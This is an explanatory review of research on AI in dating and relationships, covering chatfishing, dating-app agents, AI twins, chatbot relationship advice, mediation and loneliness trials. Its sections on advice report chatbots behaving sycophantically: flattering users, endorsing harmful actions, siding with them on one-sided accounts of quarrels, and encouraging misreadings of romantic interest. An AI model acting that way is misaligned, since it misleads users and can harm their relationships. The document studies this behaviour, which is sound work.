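A good test would keep the message the same and randomly vary what readers are told about the sender's work, such as whether it was one quick request or an hour of rewriting. An experiment by Fan and colleagues (2026), which Wang and Luppi cite, comes fairly close. The more AI was involved in an intimate message, the less effort and authenticity recipients saw in it, and a brief disclosure by the sender only partly offset this. The disclosure presumably helped because recipients already had reason to think of AI.

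### Chatfishing

People on a dating app may have only messages to judge each other by. Newser's *How AI-Flavored Flirting Is Changing Online Dating* (2025) describes "chatfishing" as using AI-generated banter to win over matches, which sometimes leads to an awkward first date when the charm is missing in person. The term adapts "catfishing", which means luring someone with a false identity. A chatfisher can be truthful about their name, job and photographs and still give a false impression of what they are like to talk to.

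AI-written messages are difficult to spot. Scientific American compares chats between daters to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. By 2025 ChatGPT was fooling judges more than 70% of the time. Daters have a harder task, because the judges know that one of the two is a machine.

Lennart Ante studied what he calls the Cyrano effect by interviewing 23 people who had used AI to write dating profiles or messages and 22 who suspected or had confirmed that a match had done so, according to Constructor University's *Love at first prompt?*. The name refers to Edmond Rostand's play, in which Cyrano writes the love letters that another man sends to Roxane. People who received AI-assisted messages described something like betrayal, while the senders were torn between wanting to seem authentic and using AI to do so.

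Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from the interviews that a specific and slightly awkward message may now be the more honest one. Looking for such messages could work for a while. But a user can ask a chatbot for an awkward message as easily as a smooth one, so daters who want reliable evidence will probably have to move sooner to a phone call or a meeting. The publication also notes that AI can help people with social anxiety or a language barrier. A rule that treats all AI help as deception would hurt these people most.

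### Sending a bot to do the talking

Dating apps already suggest opening messages and polish profiles. An agent is a program that would go further, holding whole conversations with matches while its owner does something else. That requires matches who are willing to talk to it, but daters are much more interested in having an agent than in talking to someone else's.

*Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of 2,617 users of the dating platform Fledge.Love. Respondents saw mock-ups of an AI agent, then were asked how they would feel if it talked to a potential partner while they were away, and how they would feel if somebody else's agent replied to them. About 41% were more favourable to sending their own agent than to engaging with another person's, while only 2% were more favourable to engaging with another person's.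 36% rejected both, and 11% fully accepted both.

In one group, which made up about a quarter of respondents, 98% wanted to try an agent or might try one, but only 10% would fully engage with an agent that contacted them.

To see what this would mean for an app, the researchers multiplied the average willingness to send an agent by the average willingness to engage with one, as if the app paired users at random:

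- counting only a definite yes: 0.38 × 0.116 = 4.4% of pairings
- giving half credit for "might": 0.50 × 0.256 = 12.8% of pairings

Most messages from agents would therefore go to people who don't want them. The app could limit agents to users who would accept one, but that would exclude about two-thirds of those who want to send one. Directing agents to the most receptive quarter of users would roughly triple the rate of engagement. But the researchers acknowledge that interest in agents was higher among people whose matches rarely turn into conversations and who feel bad about it, so the app would be directing agents to some of its most frustrated users.

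Women were less receptive than men to both sending an agent and hearing from one. Less intrusive features were more popular. In a separate survey of 2,894 users, about 80% of those who gave a rating were interested in an AI-written description of how they and a match might fit together, and 62% in AI tips for messaging.

None of this is evidence of how people behave when a real agent writes to them. *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating* (Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues, 2026) discloses that the company designed the surveys and that two of its employees are among the authors. More than 90% of respondents to the survey about agents answered in Russian. Respondents also had two ways to refuse when asked about receiving an agent's message, including "That's weird, I only want to chat with a real person", but only one when asked about sending. That may have widened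 the gap, though probably not enough to produce a ratio of 19 to 1.

### Can software twins predict who will get on?

Some developers want users' AI agents to talk to each other before the users do. Each user would have a "twin", a chatbot instructed to act like that person, and the app would introduce people whose twins' conversation went well. This avoids sending bots to people who don't want to talk to them, but it is only useful if the twins' conversation helps predict how the users' own conversation would go.

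The early evidence on dating is weak. *Love First, Know Later* (Shang, Yan and Liu, 2025) simulated dates between people from an older speed-dating dataset and used a language model to judge how well each pair got on. Given a random couple who had matched in real life and a random couple who hadn't, the simulation ranked the matched couple higher 60% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 61% using the same information without simulating anything. The paper also proves that matches become ideal as the simulated people come to behave like the real ones, but making them do so is hard and may not be possible.

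Poor predictions may reflect how hard attraction is to predict, rather than a flaw in the AI. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites speed-dating research in which the largest part of attraction was specific to the two people, and questionnaires completed beforehand could not predict it. A simulated conversation is at least an attempt to capture what happens between a particular pair.

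Ye and colleagues tested AI twins on liking between strangers, which is easier to study than romance. They used recordings of video calls of at least 25 minutes, after which people had rated how much they liked each other. For 355 pairs, they built a twin of each person from a questionnaire and excerpts of that person's calls with others. They simulated each pair's first conversation four times and used a language model to rate how much each twin liked the other. They then measured how closely these ratings correlated with the participants' own.

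| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with real liking |
|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.24 |
| Twins' conversation | 0.28 |
| The real conversation, read by the same model | 0.32 |
| Questionnaires plus each person's past ratings | 0.33 |

The twins came surprisingly close to the real call. When the researchers substituted another pair's simulated conversation, the correlation disappeared, so the result depended on who was talking to whom. But all four correlations are modest, and the best prediction used no conversation, only how much each person had liked, and been liked by, earlier partners. Training the twins to sound more like their owners didn't improve the predictions, and in a second round of tests it made them worse, partly because those twins kept repeating themselves.

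Twins predicted individual feelings poorly. They correctly identified which of the two people liked the other more in 53% to 54% of pairs, where guessing would be right in 50%. Their most plausible use is for new members, who have no past ratings for an app to use. For these members, adding the twins' conversation to the questionnaires raised the correlation from about 0.22 to 0.28, but with only 355 pairs, an improvement of that size could be due to chance.

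## How good is AI as an adviser and practice partner?

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel usually get a fluent, sympathetic answer. In one blind test, readers rated ChatGPT's replies to couples slightly above therapists' replies. Chatbots also side with the user more often than other people do. Experiments show that an approving chatbot leaves people less willing to make up than a critical one does, but they haven't shown that approval is worse than a balanced answer or no advice. The evidence that practising with AI helps in real encounters is much weaker.

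### Only one side of the story

A chatbot usually has only the user's account of a quarrel, whereas a friend may know both people and a couples therapist can ask each of them what happened. McMaster University's *Why people are turning to AI first for relationship advice* points out that a chatbot can turn this account into a coherent, confident interpretation while leaving out the couple's history, the balance of power between them or what the other person said. A trained professional would probe for such gaps. A chatbot can ask about them too, but the answers still come from the user.

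Training on people's preferences adds to the problem, because the person rating a reply about a quarrel is one of the people in it. If ChatGPT tells Ruth that she was unfair to her boyfriend, she may rate the reply badly, and he doesn't get to rate it. In a letter to *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University similarly called sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of the signals used in training, according to the blog Simanaitis Says (2026). The same training may also encourage users to become attached to a chatbot.

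Relationship advice seems especially prone to sycophancy. In its study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of all conversations but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude sometimes agreed that the other person was in the wrong based only on the user's account, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

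Anthropic offers two explanations, one-sided accounts and pressure from users. People disputed Claude's answer in 21% of relationship conversations, against an average of 15% in other areas, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with such pushback and 9% of those without it. But the extra pushback can explain very little of the difference:

(21% − 15%) × (18% − 9%) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

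The gap between relationships and guidance in general is 16 points. Something other than pushback must cause most of that gap, unless pushback has a much stronger effect in conversations about relationships. The one-sided account is a plausible cause.

### One quarrel, four replies

Suppose Ruth's boyfriend promises to spend a weekend at her mother's house but cancels on Friday evening, saying he is exhausted. Ruth goes alone and ignores his messages until Sunday night, then asks a chatbot whether that was wrong. The chatbot could answer in at least four ways (the replies are invented).

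| Kind of reply | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Affirms what the user did | "You were hurt and you needed space. Not replying was a healthy way to look after yourself." |
| Neutral | Gives several perspectives without taking a side | "The silence gave you time to calm down. He may have been worried, or felt that you were punishing him." |
| Challenging | Questions the user's reasoning | "You're upset that he let you down. Did ignoring him give him any chance to put it right?" |
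| Disapproving | Tells the user she was wrong | "Ignoring him all weekend was unfair, and you owe him an apology." |

The flattery in a sycophantic reply is easy to miss because it isn't as direct as "you were right". In a real example from Stanford University (2026), a user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

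The best reply for Ruth depends on facts that may not be in the chat. If her boyfriend had been ill all week, she probably owes him an apology. But if he had sent thirty angry messages on Friday night, ignoring them may have been sensible, and the disapproving reply would be bad advice. An adviser who always criticises the user has the same problem as one who always approves, because neither bases the verdict on what happened.

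Distinguishing the four kinds of reply also helps in interpreting the research. One set of experiments compared approval with disapproval, another compared approval with neutrality, and their findings about quarrels were rather different.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

The most influential measurements come from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The study tested 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements describing actions that could cause harm. Another language model then judged whether each reply approved of what the user had done.

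The summary figure is that models affirm users' actions 49% more often than people do, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. For requests for advice, the paper reports a 48% difference from a human rate of 39%, which would put the models at about 87%.

That rate covers only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved. A typical model did one or the other for about 885 of the 3,027 requests. Its other replies were neutral, irrelevant or only implicitly approving, such as those that answered the question without commenting on what the user had done. Explicit approval therefore made up roughly a quarter of all its replies. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that models still approved much more often than people did when the team counted these other replies in different ways.

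The Reddit result is harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. A model choosing at random between the two sides would have done so in 50%. The models therefore often disagreed with the forum, but a fair test of favouritism would also need posts where the forum had backed the writer. The models also had to answer with only a verdict, which is not how chatbots normally give advice. They approved of the harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, 47% of the time.

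Meng's letter questioned the human comparison because the people in it were strangers with no stake in the quarrel. A close friend might side with the user more often, or might be franker because the friendship can survive it. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* accepts that any single human baseline is imperfect and that a comparison with friends could go either way, but defends using strangers because people often treat AI as a neutral outside opinion. The results also held when paid online workers replaced the Reddit forum as judges.

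These figures are for models the team tested between March and August 2025. Developers have since released many newer ones, and at least one developer, Anthropic, reports progress. It trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship problems that imitated the ways users push back, and found that its sycophancy rate in relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6. The test was hard because the new model had to continue real conversations in which an older model had already been sycophantic. But Anthropic was testing its own product, used Claude to grade the results, and acknowledges that other changes between the two versions could explain some of the improvement.

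### Does approval make people less willing to apologise?

Cheng and colleagues also ran three preregistered experiments, publishing their plans before they collected the data. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels adapted from Reddit, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

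Participants then rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship. Three statements measured this willingness: that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves so that the same thing wouldn't happen again. The table compares people who received approval with those who received disapproval.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
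|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, varying the adviser's label | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The 10% is about half a point on a seven-point scale. This result is the most relevant of the three because these people had a real relationship in mind. The smaller effect makes sense because people know far more about their own quarrels than about one they have just read about, so a chatbot's opinion should change their minds less.

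Approval affected what people wrote as well as their ratings. In the imagined quarrels, participants wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

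In the live chat, participants rated the approving chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality than the non-approving chatbot's and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also trusted its competence and integrity more. Changing the tone from warm to machine-like made no significant difference to participants' willingness to repair the relationship, so a colder chatbot would not necessarily be safer. Participants who were told that a person had written the reply rated it higher than those who thought it came from AI, but the label didn't significantly change how much the advice influenced them.

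### Compared with what?

All these differences are between approval and disapproval. In the live chat, willingness to repair was roughly 4.9 points after disapproval and 4.4 after approval. The experiment can't show whether approval lowered willingness from 4.9, disapproval raised it from 4.4, or both had some effect, because it didn't measure people who had talked to nobody. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

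A second difficulty is that no outsider judged who was at fault in the real quarrels, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous ones. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. A chatbot that made those participants more willing to apologise and to change themselves was giving them worse advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, criticise the choice of comparison and report an experiment that included people who didn't use a chatbot. In it, 1,500 participants made decisions such as how much money to share with a stranger. After saying which way they were leaning, some decided alone, some consulted an ordinary chatbot and some consulted one told to be more sycophantic.

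The ordinary chatbot was biased, being 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet people who started out leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they used it than if they decided alone. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it didn't leave them significantly further apart than deciding alone.

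Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a flattering chatbot supplies useful information, and that users who expect flattery make allowances for it. This probably applies less well to quarrels, because a chatbot can explain how an investment works from general knowledge but lacks the information to explain why Ruth's boyfriend cancelled. It could still suggest a reason she hadn't considered, so it may still help, but less. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that biased advice is always worse than none, but it isn't direct evidence about relationships.

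*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence in a footnote, which describes an extra study of 1,099 people. Each participant had one conversation with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI about a conflict with another person. The sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and Lee co-wrote this paper, so the disagreement is not between rival teams.

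The two teams' findings are compatible if much of the gap in the earlier experiments came from the disapproving chatbot. The teams also measured different things. Ruth could understand why her boyfriend was worried and still feel less inclined to apologise after a chatbot had praised her silence. Also, one study that finds no significant effect doesn't prove that there is none.

The experiments support the claim that people are less willing to make up after approving replies than after critical ones. They give much less support to the popular claim that ordinary chatbots make people worse at handling conflict than they would be without them. To test the second claim, researchers would need to compare all four kinds of reply with no chat, and preferably check a week later who had apologised.

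### After weeks of agreement

The extra study was a check on a larger project about what happens when people get used to an agreeable adviser. Ibrahim and colleagues ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants. They instructed the sycophantic AI to affirm users' views, and used a second step to remove any validating language from the neutral AI's replies. Both AIs ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

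In the first study, 228 people said what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem. They cared more about receiving understanding and validation from someone close to them than from an AI (*d* = 0.77 and 0.64), but wanted practical information equally from both. In the next study, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the two AIs. They rated the sycophantic one no higher for information but higher for understanding and validation, the things people mainly look for in friends and family.

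In the third study, 592 people talked to one of the AIs about a problem, then thought about discussing it with a particular friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand (*d* = 0.18) and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26). Both effects are small, and the study didn't record whether the conversations took place or how they went.

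The fourth study lasted three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. At the end:

- People with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, *d* = 0.20), though they spent no less time with others.
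- They felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, against 0.56 in the neutral group.
- They still preferred to take problems to friends and family, but by a smaller margin than the neutral group.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that effortless understanding from an AI makes friends seem less satisfying by comparison. Consistent with this, people for whom the AI came close to matching their friends tended to be less satisfied with their friends. But that part of the evidence is only a correlation, and dissatisfaction with friends could make an AI seem more understanding.

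The satisfaction result compares sycophantic AI with neutral AI, and the people without an AI answered surveys only at the start and end. An AI with no warmth might make friends look better, in which case the neutral group would be the unusual one. The researchers had also listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so the finding is less secure than one about a main outcome. They chose topics where the user was considering something possibly unwise, so that agreement would matter more than in a typical conversation. Still, the groups were assigned at random and few people dropped out, so the difference between the two AIs is probably real, if small.

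Despite this, people tend to choose the agreeable version. In the final study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled AIs, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the AI they most wanted to continue with, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI more often called its advice objective.

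People seem to want only a limited amount of flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already fairly sycophantic. So a company that wants to please its users has a reason to retain some sycophancy, but not to keep adding more.

### ChatGPT against couples therapists

Some of the favourable evidence concerns the quality of AI's replies. *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with 13 experts, most of them with a background in couple therapy. The experts, who knew they were competing with ChatGPT, wrote responses to 18 short scenes from couple therapy. Other experts voted for the best human response to each scene, and the research team chose the best of ChatGPT's. A panel of 830 Americans then read one or the other without being told who had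 written it.

Readers could barely tell ChatGPT's responses from the therapists'. They correctly identified the therapists' responses 56% of the time and ChatGPT's 51% of the time. They also rated each response on qualities such as empathy and whether a good therapist would say it. On a scale from 5 to 35, ChatGPT's responses averaged 27.7 and the therapists' averaged 26.1.

The paper reports this difference as *d* = 1.63, which would be a very large effect. By the usual formula, that implies a standard deviation of about one point, which seems too small for individual ratings on a 30-point range. The modest raw difference of 1.6 points is a better guide. ChatGPT's responses were also nearly twice as long. When the researchers scored the responses with software instead of readers, ChatGPT's advantage in empathy was no longer reliable after they adjusted for length and types of words.

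The ratings depended more on who readers thought had written a response than on who actually had. Responses that readers attributed to a therapist averaged 29.5, and those they attributed to ChatGPT averaged 23.8. This may be prejudice against AI, as Hatch and colleagues suggest, but readers may also have guessed that a machine wrote a response because they disliked it. Cheng and colleagues' experiment assigned the labels at random, so it is better evidence that people rate advice lower when they think it comes from AI.

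Writing one good response is a small part of therapy. A therapist also decides what to ask next, notices when one partner goes quiet, and remembers what happened last month. The scenes also removed the main difficulty described at the start of this section, because they came with a description of the situation and the researchers told ChatGPT to validate both partners and avoid hurting one by siding with the other. Ruth is unlikely to give it that instruction when she is alone and annoyed on a Sunday night.

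### One session of help

Trials of whole conversations are more informative, because they measure what happens to the user afterwards. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) recruited 258 people who had a specific problem in their relationship. Half of them discussed it for 20 to 30 minutes with Amanda, a version of GPT-4o instructed to act as a relationship therapist, ask one question at a time and offer no advice for at least the first ten exchanges. An ordinary assistant usually responds very differently.

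The other half did a writing exercise of similar length. They described a recent disagreement factually, then reconsidered it from the viewpoint of a neutral outsider who wanted the best for everyone. Both groups improved on 13 of 14 measures, including relationship satisfaction and confidence about solving the problem, and the gains lasted at least two weeks.

The chatbot Amanda was no better than the writing exercise on most measures. Immediately afterwards, chatbot users reported less of a pattern in which their partner makes demands and they withdraw, but the writing group was less distressed about the problem overall. The researchers had predicted that the chatbot would do better because it could respond to what people told it.

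The chatbot, Amanda, matched an exercise that earlier research had found effective, which can be read as good news, but the trial had no group that did nothing. People volunteer for such studies when a problem is bothering them, and some problems ease within two weeks anyway, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement either activity caused. All the measures also came from one partner in each couple. The team had excluded people who reported domestic violence, frequent emotional abuse or thoughts of suicide, but Amanda still missed some possible safety concerns among the remaining participants.

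The writing exercise has the advantage that someone like Ruth can do it without AI and has to supply the perspective that a sycophantic reply leaves out. She could also ask a chatbot to take her through it, although Vowels and colleagues didn't test that combination.

A chatbot may also help after a relationship ends. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested overit, a chatbot that helps people reinterpret their beliefs about a breakup, in a preregistered randomised trial of 254 adults in the United States and Britain. They report a sustained reduction in distress after a single session. This task is more limited than advising on a quarrel. The user wants to feel better and doesn't have to decide how to treat the other person, so a one-sided account does less harm.

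### AI as a mediator

An AI mediator hears both sides, so it avoids the main weakness of AI advice. The couple described earlier used ChatGPT in roughly this way when they had it translate their arguments about chores. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested AI mediation with 164 people who played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer wanted a refund, and each side had left the other a bad review. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some a human novice, and some no mediator.

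The AI had a calming effect on the seller, whose messages went from a 0.24 share of negative emotion before it stepped in to 0.18 afterwards. Human mediators produced no significant change. The AI also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the humans. For example, it suggested that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and that both sides update their reviews.

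Calmer messages did not clearly lead to more agreements. Someone walked away from 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator, compared with 54% of those with no mediator and 58% of those with a human one. With about 50 disputes in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. There was weak evidence that the AI helped people find better deals when the two sides cared about different things.

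This dispute was very different from one between spouses. The buyer was an AI, and the only human party was pretending to be angry. The human mediators were paid online workers without professional training. Another language model rated the emotions, and its ratings agreed only moderately with people's. Both the human and AI mediators could see how much each side cared about each issue. Couples rarely provide that information, and finding out what each person wants is often most of a mediator's work.

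Some developers use AI to prepare people for a human mediator. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested this on a conflict between roommates, in two studies with 38 and 22 participants. Straight after the session, participants rated how well prepared they felt. According to the paper, future work should follow people into actual negotiations to see whether they behave differently there.

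### Practising for the real thing

Ruth could also rehearse the conversation she is dreading by asking a chatbot to play her boyfriend. She could try an opening and start again as often as she liked without affecting the relationship, and stop at any point to ask what a remark might mean. This should appeal most to people who find live conversation frightening or hard to read, including some socially anxious and some autistic people.

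*ConflictLens* (Chun, Zhang and Xia, 2025) presents a system of this kind for couples. The user uploads a real conflict, receives an evaluation of their behaviour and marks which parts of it were negative. They then practise different responses with a simulated partner. Three experts who tried the system found it realistic and useful for reflection. This is a reasonable first check on a prototype, but it doesn't show whether users handle conflict better at home.

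Petrova (2026), in *Therapists test an AI dating simulator to help chronically single men*, reports early results from an experiment in which men who had long been single worked through a guided dating simulation. Over three months, those who completed it reported less loneliness and less mental and sexual distress. These results are worthwhile, but a man can feel less lonely without getting better at talking to a date. The guidance may also have mattered as much as the simulation.

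The qualities that make a chatbot comfortable to practise with could also limit what people learn. Someone with social anxiety usually fears being judged by another person, so they may stay calm with a program. An autistic user may get used to a partner that explains everything and never changes the subject. A sycophantic partner would be worse still, because if the simulated boyfriend softens at Ruth's first apology every time, she learns that first apologies work. The simulation may also be a poor likeness of him, since the AI twins in Ye and colleagues' study could hardly identify which of two people liked the other more.

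Rehearsal may still be useful without an accurate simulation, because saying a difficult sentence aloud several times can make it easier to say to anyone. A convincing trial would randomly assign people to practise with a chatbot, practise with a person or wait. Observers who didn't know which group each person was in would then rate that person's conversation with a stranger. For couples, researchers would instead ask each participant's partner a month later whether the arguments had changed.

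## Does talking to a chatbot make people less lonely?

People usually feel less lonely right after talking to a chatbot, but there is little evidence that the relief lasts. In trials lasting two and three weeks, chatbot users ended up no less lonely than people who kept a diary or played word games. In the largest trial, they ended up lonelier than people who carried on as usual.

State loneliness (how lonely someone feels at the moment) can change within minutes, while lasting loneliness (how lonely they generally feel) changes slowly. Ruth's Saturday conversation may well make her feel less lonely as she falls asleep that night but not change her answers to a loneliness questionnaire the next Thursday.

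### Fifteen minutes with Jessie

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiments on state loneliness. In one, participants each spent 15 minutes either chatting with a chatbot called Jessie, texting a stranger, using YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with Jessie believing it was a person. Participants rated their current loneliness before and after, on a scale that runs to 100.

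| Activity | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Human stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a person and better than YouTube. The groups were too small to establish either claim. Based on the published averages and test statistics, loneliness fell 3.7 points more with the chatbot than with YouTube, with a margin of error of about 4.7 points. The true difference between the chatbot and the stranger could be as much as six or seven points in either direction, which is as large as the whole effect.

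The chatbot's advantage over doing nothing is much clearer, but people in the "nothing" group had to sit for 15 minutes without a device, another person or a pet, which made them lonelier. Few lonely people with a phone would choose to do that.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the companion also did better than journaling. None of the six studies in the 2024 working paper had a journaling group, so this comparison presumably comes from the later journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026).

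Participants felt less lonely after the chat than they had expected. If that is typical, some lonely people may avoid chatbots that would help them for an evening. But participants also felt less lonely than they had expected after watching YouTube, so the misjudgment was not specific to chatbots.

### Why a warm chatbot works better than a cold one

De Freitas and colleagues think the relief comes mainly from feeling heard, the sense that someone has received what you said with attention, empathy and respect. To test this, they randomly assigned 1,381 people to one of three chatbots, all running on the same OpenAI model. One, called Jessie, was caring and friendly. The second was a formal assistant that would help with any topic but offered no emotional response. The third could only convert units, do simple arithmetic and correct grammar.

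Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, and barely changed with the limited chatbot. Ratings of feeling heard followed the same order, at 71, 25 and 12 out of 100. In a statistical model, feeling heard explained more of Jessie's advantage than the chatbot's perceived competence did.

Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the caring chatbot gave more relief than the formal one. It is less certain that feeling heard contributed to that relief, because participants rated how heard they felt after the chat, along with their loneliness. Someone who had cheered up for another reason, such as enjoying the jokes, might also have rated the chatbot as more understanding.

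Despite this result, general-purpose chatbots may also provide this relief. The formal assistant was probably colder than the assistants people use, since ordinary ChatGPT often wrote empathetic messages in the trial by Fang and colleagues. Ruth's conversations with ChatGPT about her mother may be more like talking to Jessie than to the formal assistant.

Asking people about loneliness before the chat in these experiments may have told them what the researchers were looking for. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 713 people and asked about loneliness only afterwards. Loneliness scores averaged 25.6 for people who had talked to the companion and 36.9 for those who had talked to the limited chatbot (*d* = 0.40). This makes it unlikely that the earlier questions created the effect.

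### A week of daily chats

The team also had people talk to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only answered the daily loneliness questions. Average loneliness fell from 36.6 before each chat to 30.7 after it. The after-chat ratings were about five points lower than the control group's, although the difference was statistically significant on only four of the seven days.

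People gave those ratings right after the chat, so they measure the same brief relief as the single sessions. How lonely people were when they came back the next day is a better sign of lasting change. The control group's average works out at roughly 36, about the same as the chatbot group's average before a chat. Most of each day's relief therefore seems to have worn off by the next session.

Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both the chatbot group and the control group, so the decline can't simply be credited to the chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have felt cared for by the daily check-ins, even when these were only a short questionnaire.

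Talking to a chatbot can help on a lonely night, even though the relief has to be renewed every day and doesn't treat the cause of the loneliness. Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, compares a chatbot to a "digital painkiller" in an interview with Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*.

### Two weeks with another student

Li's own trial measured loneliness before the study and again on day 15, so its results don't depend on how people felt minutes after a chat. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that her team randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another first-year student, chat with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence about their day. The students did this every day for two weeks.

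Over two weeks, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer, and by about 2% both among those who used the chatbot Sam and among those who wrote a one-sentence journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students who used Sam reported less negative mood after a chat than those who wrote the journal, but their loneliness fell by about the same amount.

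This is compatible with the earlier experiment in which a stranger and a chatbot gave similar relief. The stranger in that experiment was gone after 15 minutes, while Li's students texted the same person every day, someone new to the same university who could become a friend. About a third exchanged contact details. When the team left the chat rooms open for another week, 33% of the human pairs continued, compared with 14% of the students with Sam and 3% of the journal writers.

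Li told Hepburn that the team gave Sam, the chatbot, a memory, so it could bring up a barbecue a student had mentioned three days earlier. Forgetting each conversation would have put it at an unfair disadvantage. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and a newer chatbot might do better. But more empathy alone probably wouldn't be enough, because Sam already scored higher for empathy than the human partners did when the researchers used a GPT model to rate about 2,000 of the daily conversations.

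The human pairs also had an advantage that is harder to dismiss: they met briefly in person before they started texting (Petrova, 2026, *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*; Metko, in the newsletter BrainPost). We can't tell from the trial how much of the 9% came from the meeting and how much from the texts. This matters a great deal for the theory that human words comfort people in a way that a machine's words can't, but less to a university deciding whether to introduce new students to each other or give them a chatbot, because the university could arrange the meetings too.

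Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. Students expressed less empathy to the chatbot, Sam, than to their human partners, which fits her explanation but doesn't test it. A fellow student can also truthfully say they're homesick too, or invite someone to a game night. Any of these differences could account for the result.

The average student was not very lonely at the start, so the trial provides little evidence about severe loneliness. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, notes that students have many chances to meet people and says a chatbot might be more valuable to someone isolated, such as an elderly adult.

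### Three weeks of Replika

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested Replika, a commercial companion, instead of a chatbot built for research. It randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, relationships with family and friends, or social health, which an 18-item questionnaire measured as satisfaction with one's social life and support.

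This is good evidence against a large effect in either direction, but poor evidence against a small one. For a trial with 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the smallest difference that researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting is approximately:

*d* = 2.8 × √(1/78 + 1/77) ≈ 0.45

The 2.8 comes from the 80% chance and the usual threshold for statistical significance. A difference of 0.2, which is typical of the effects in this field, would probably have gone undetected.

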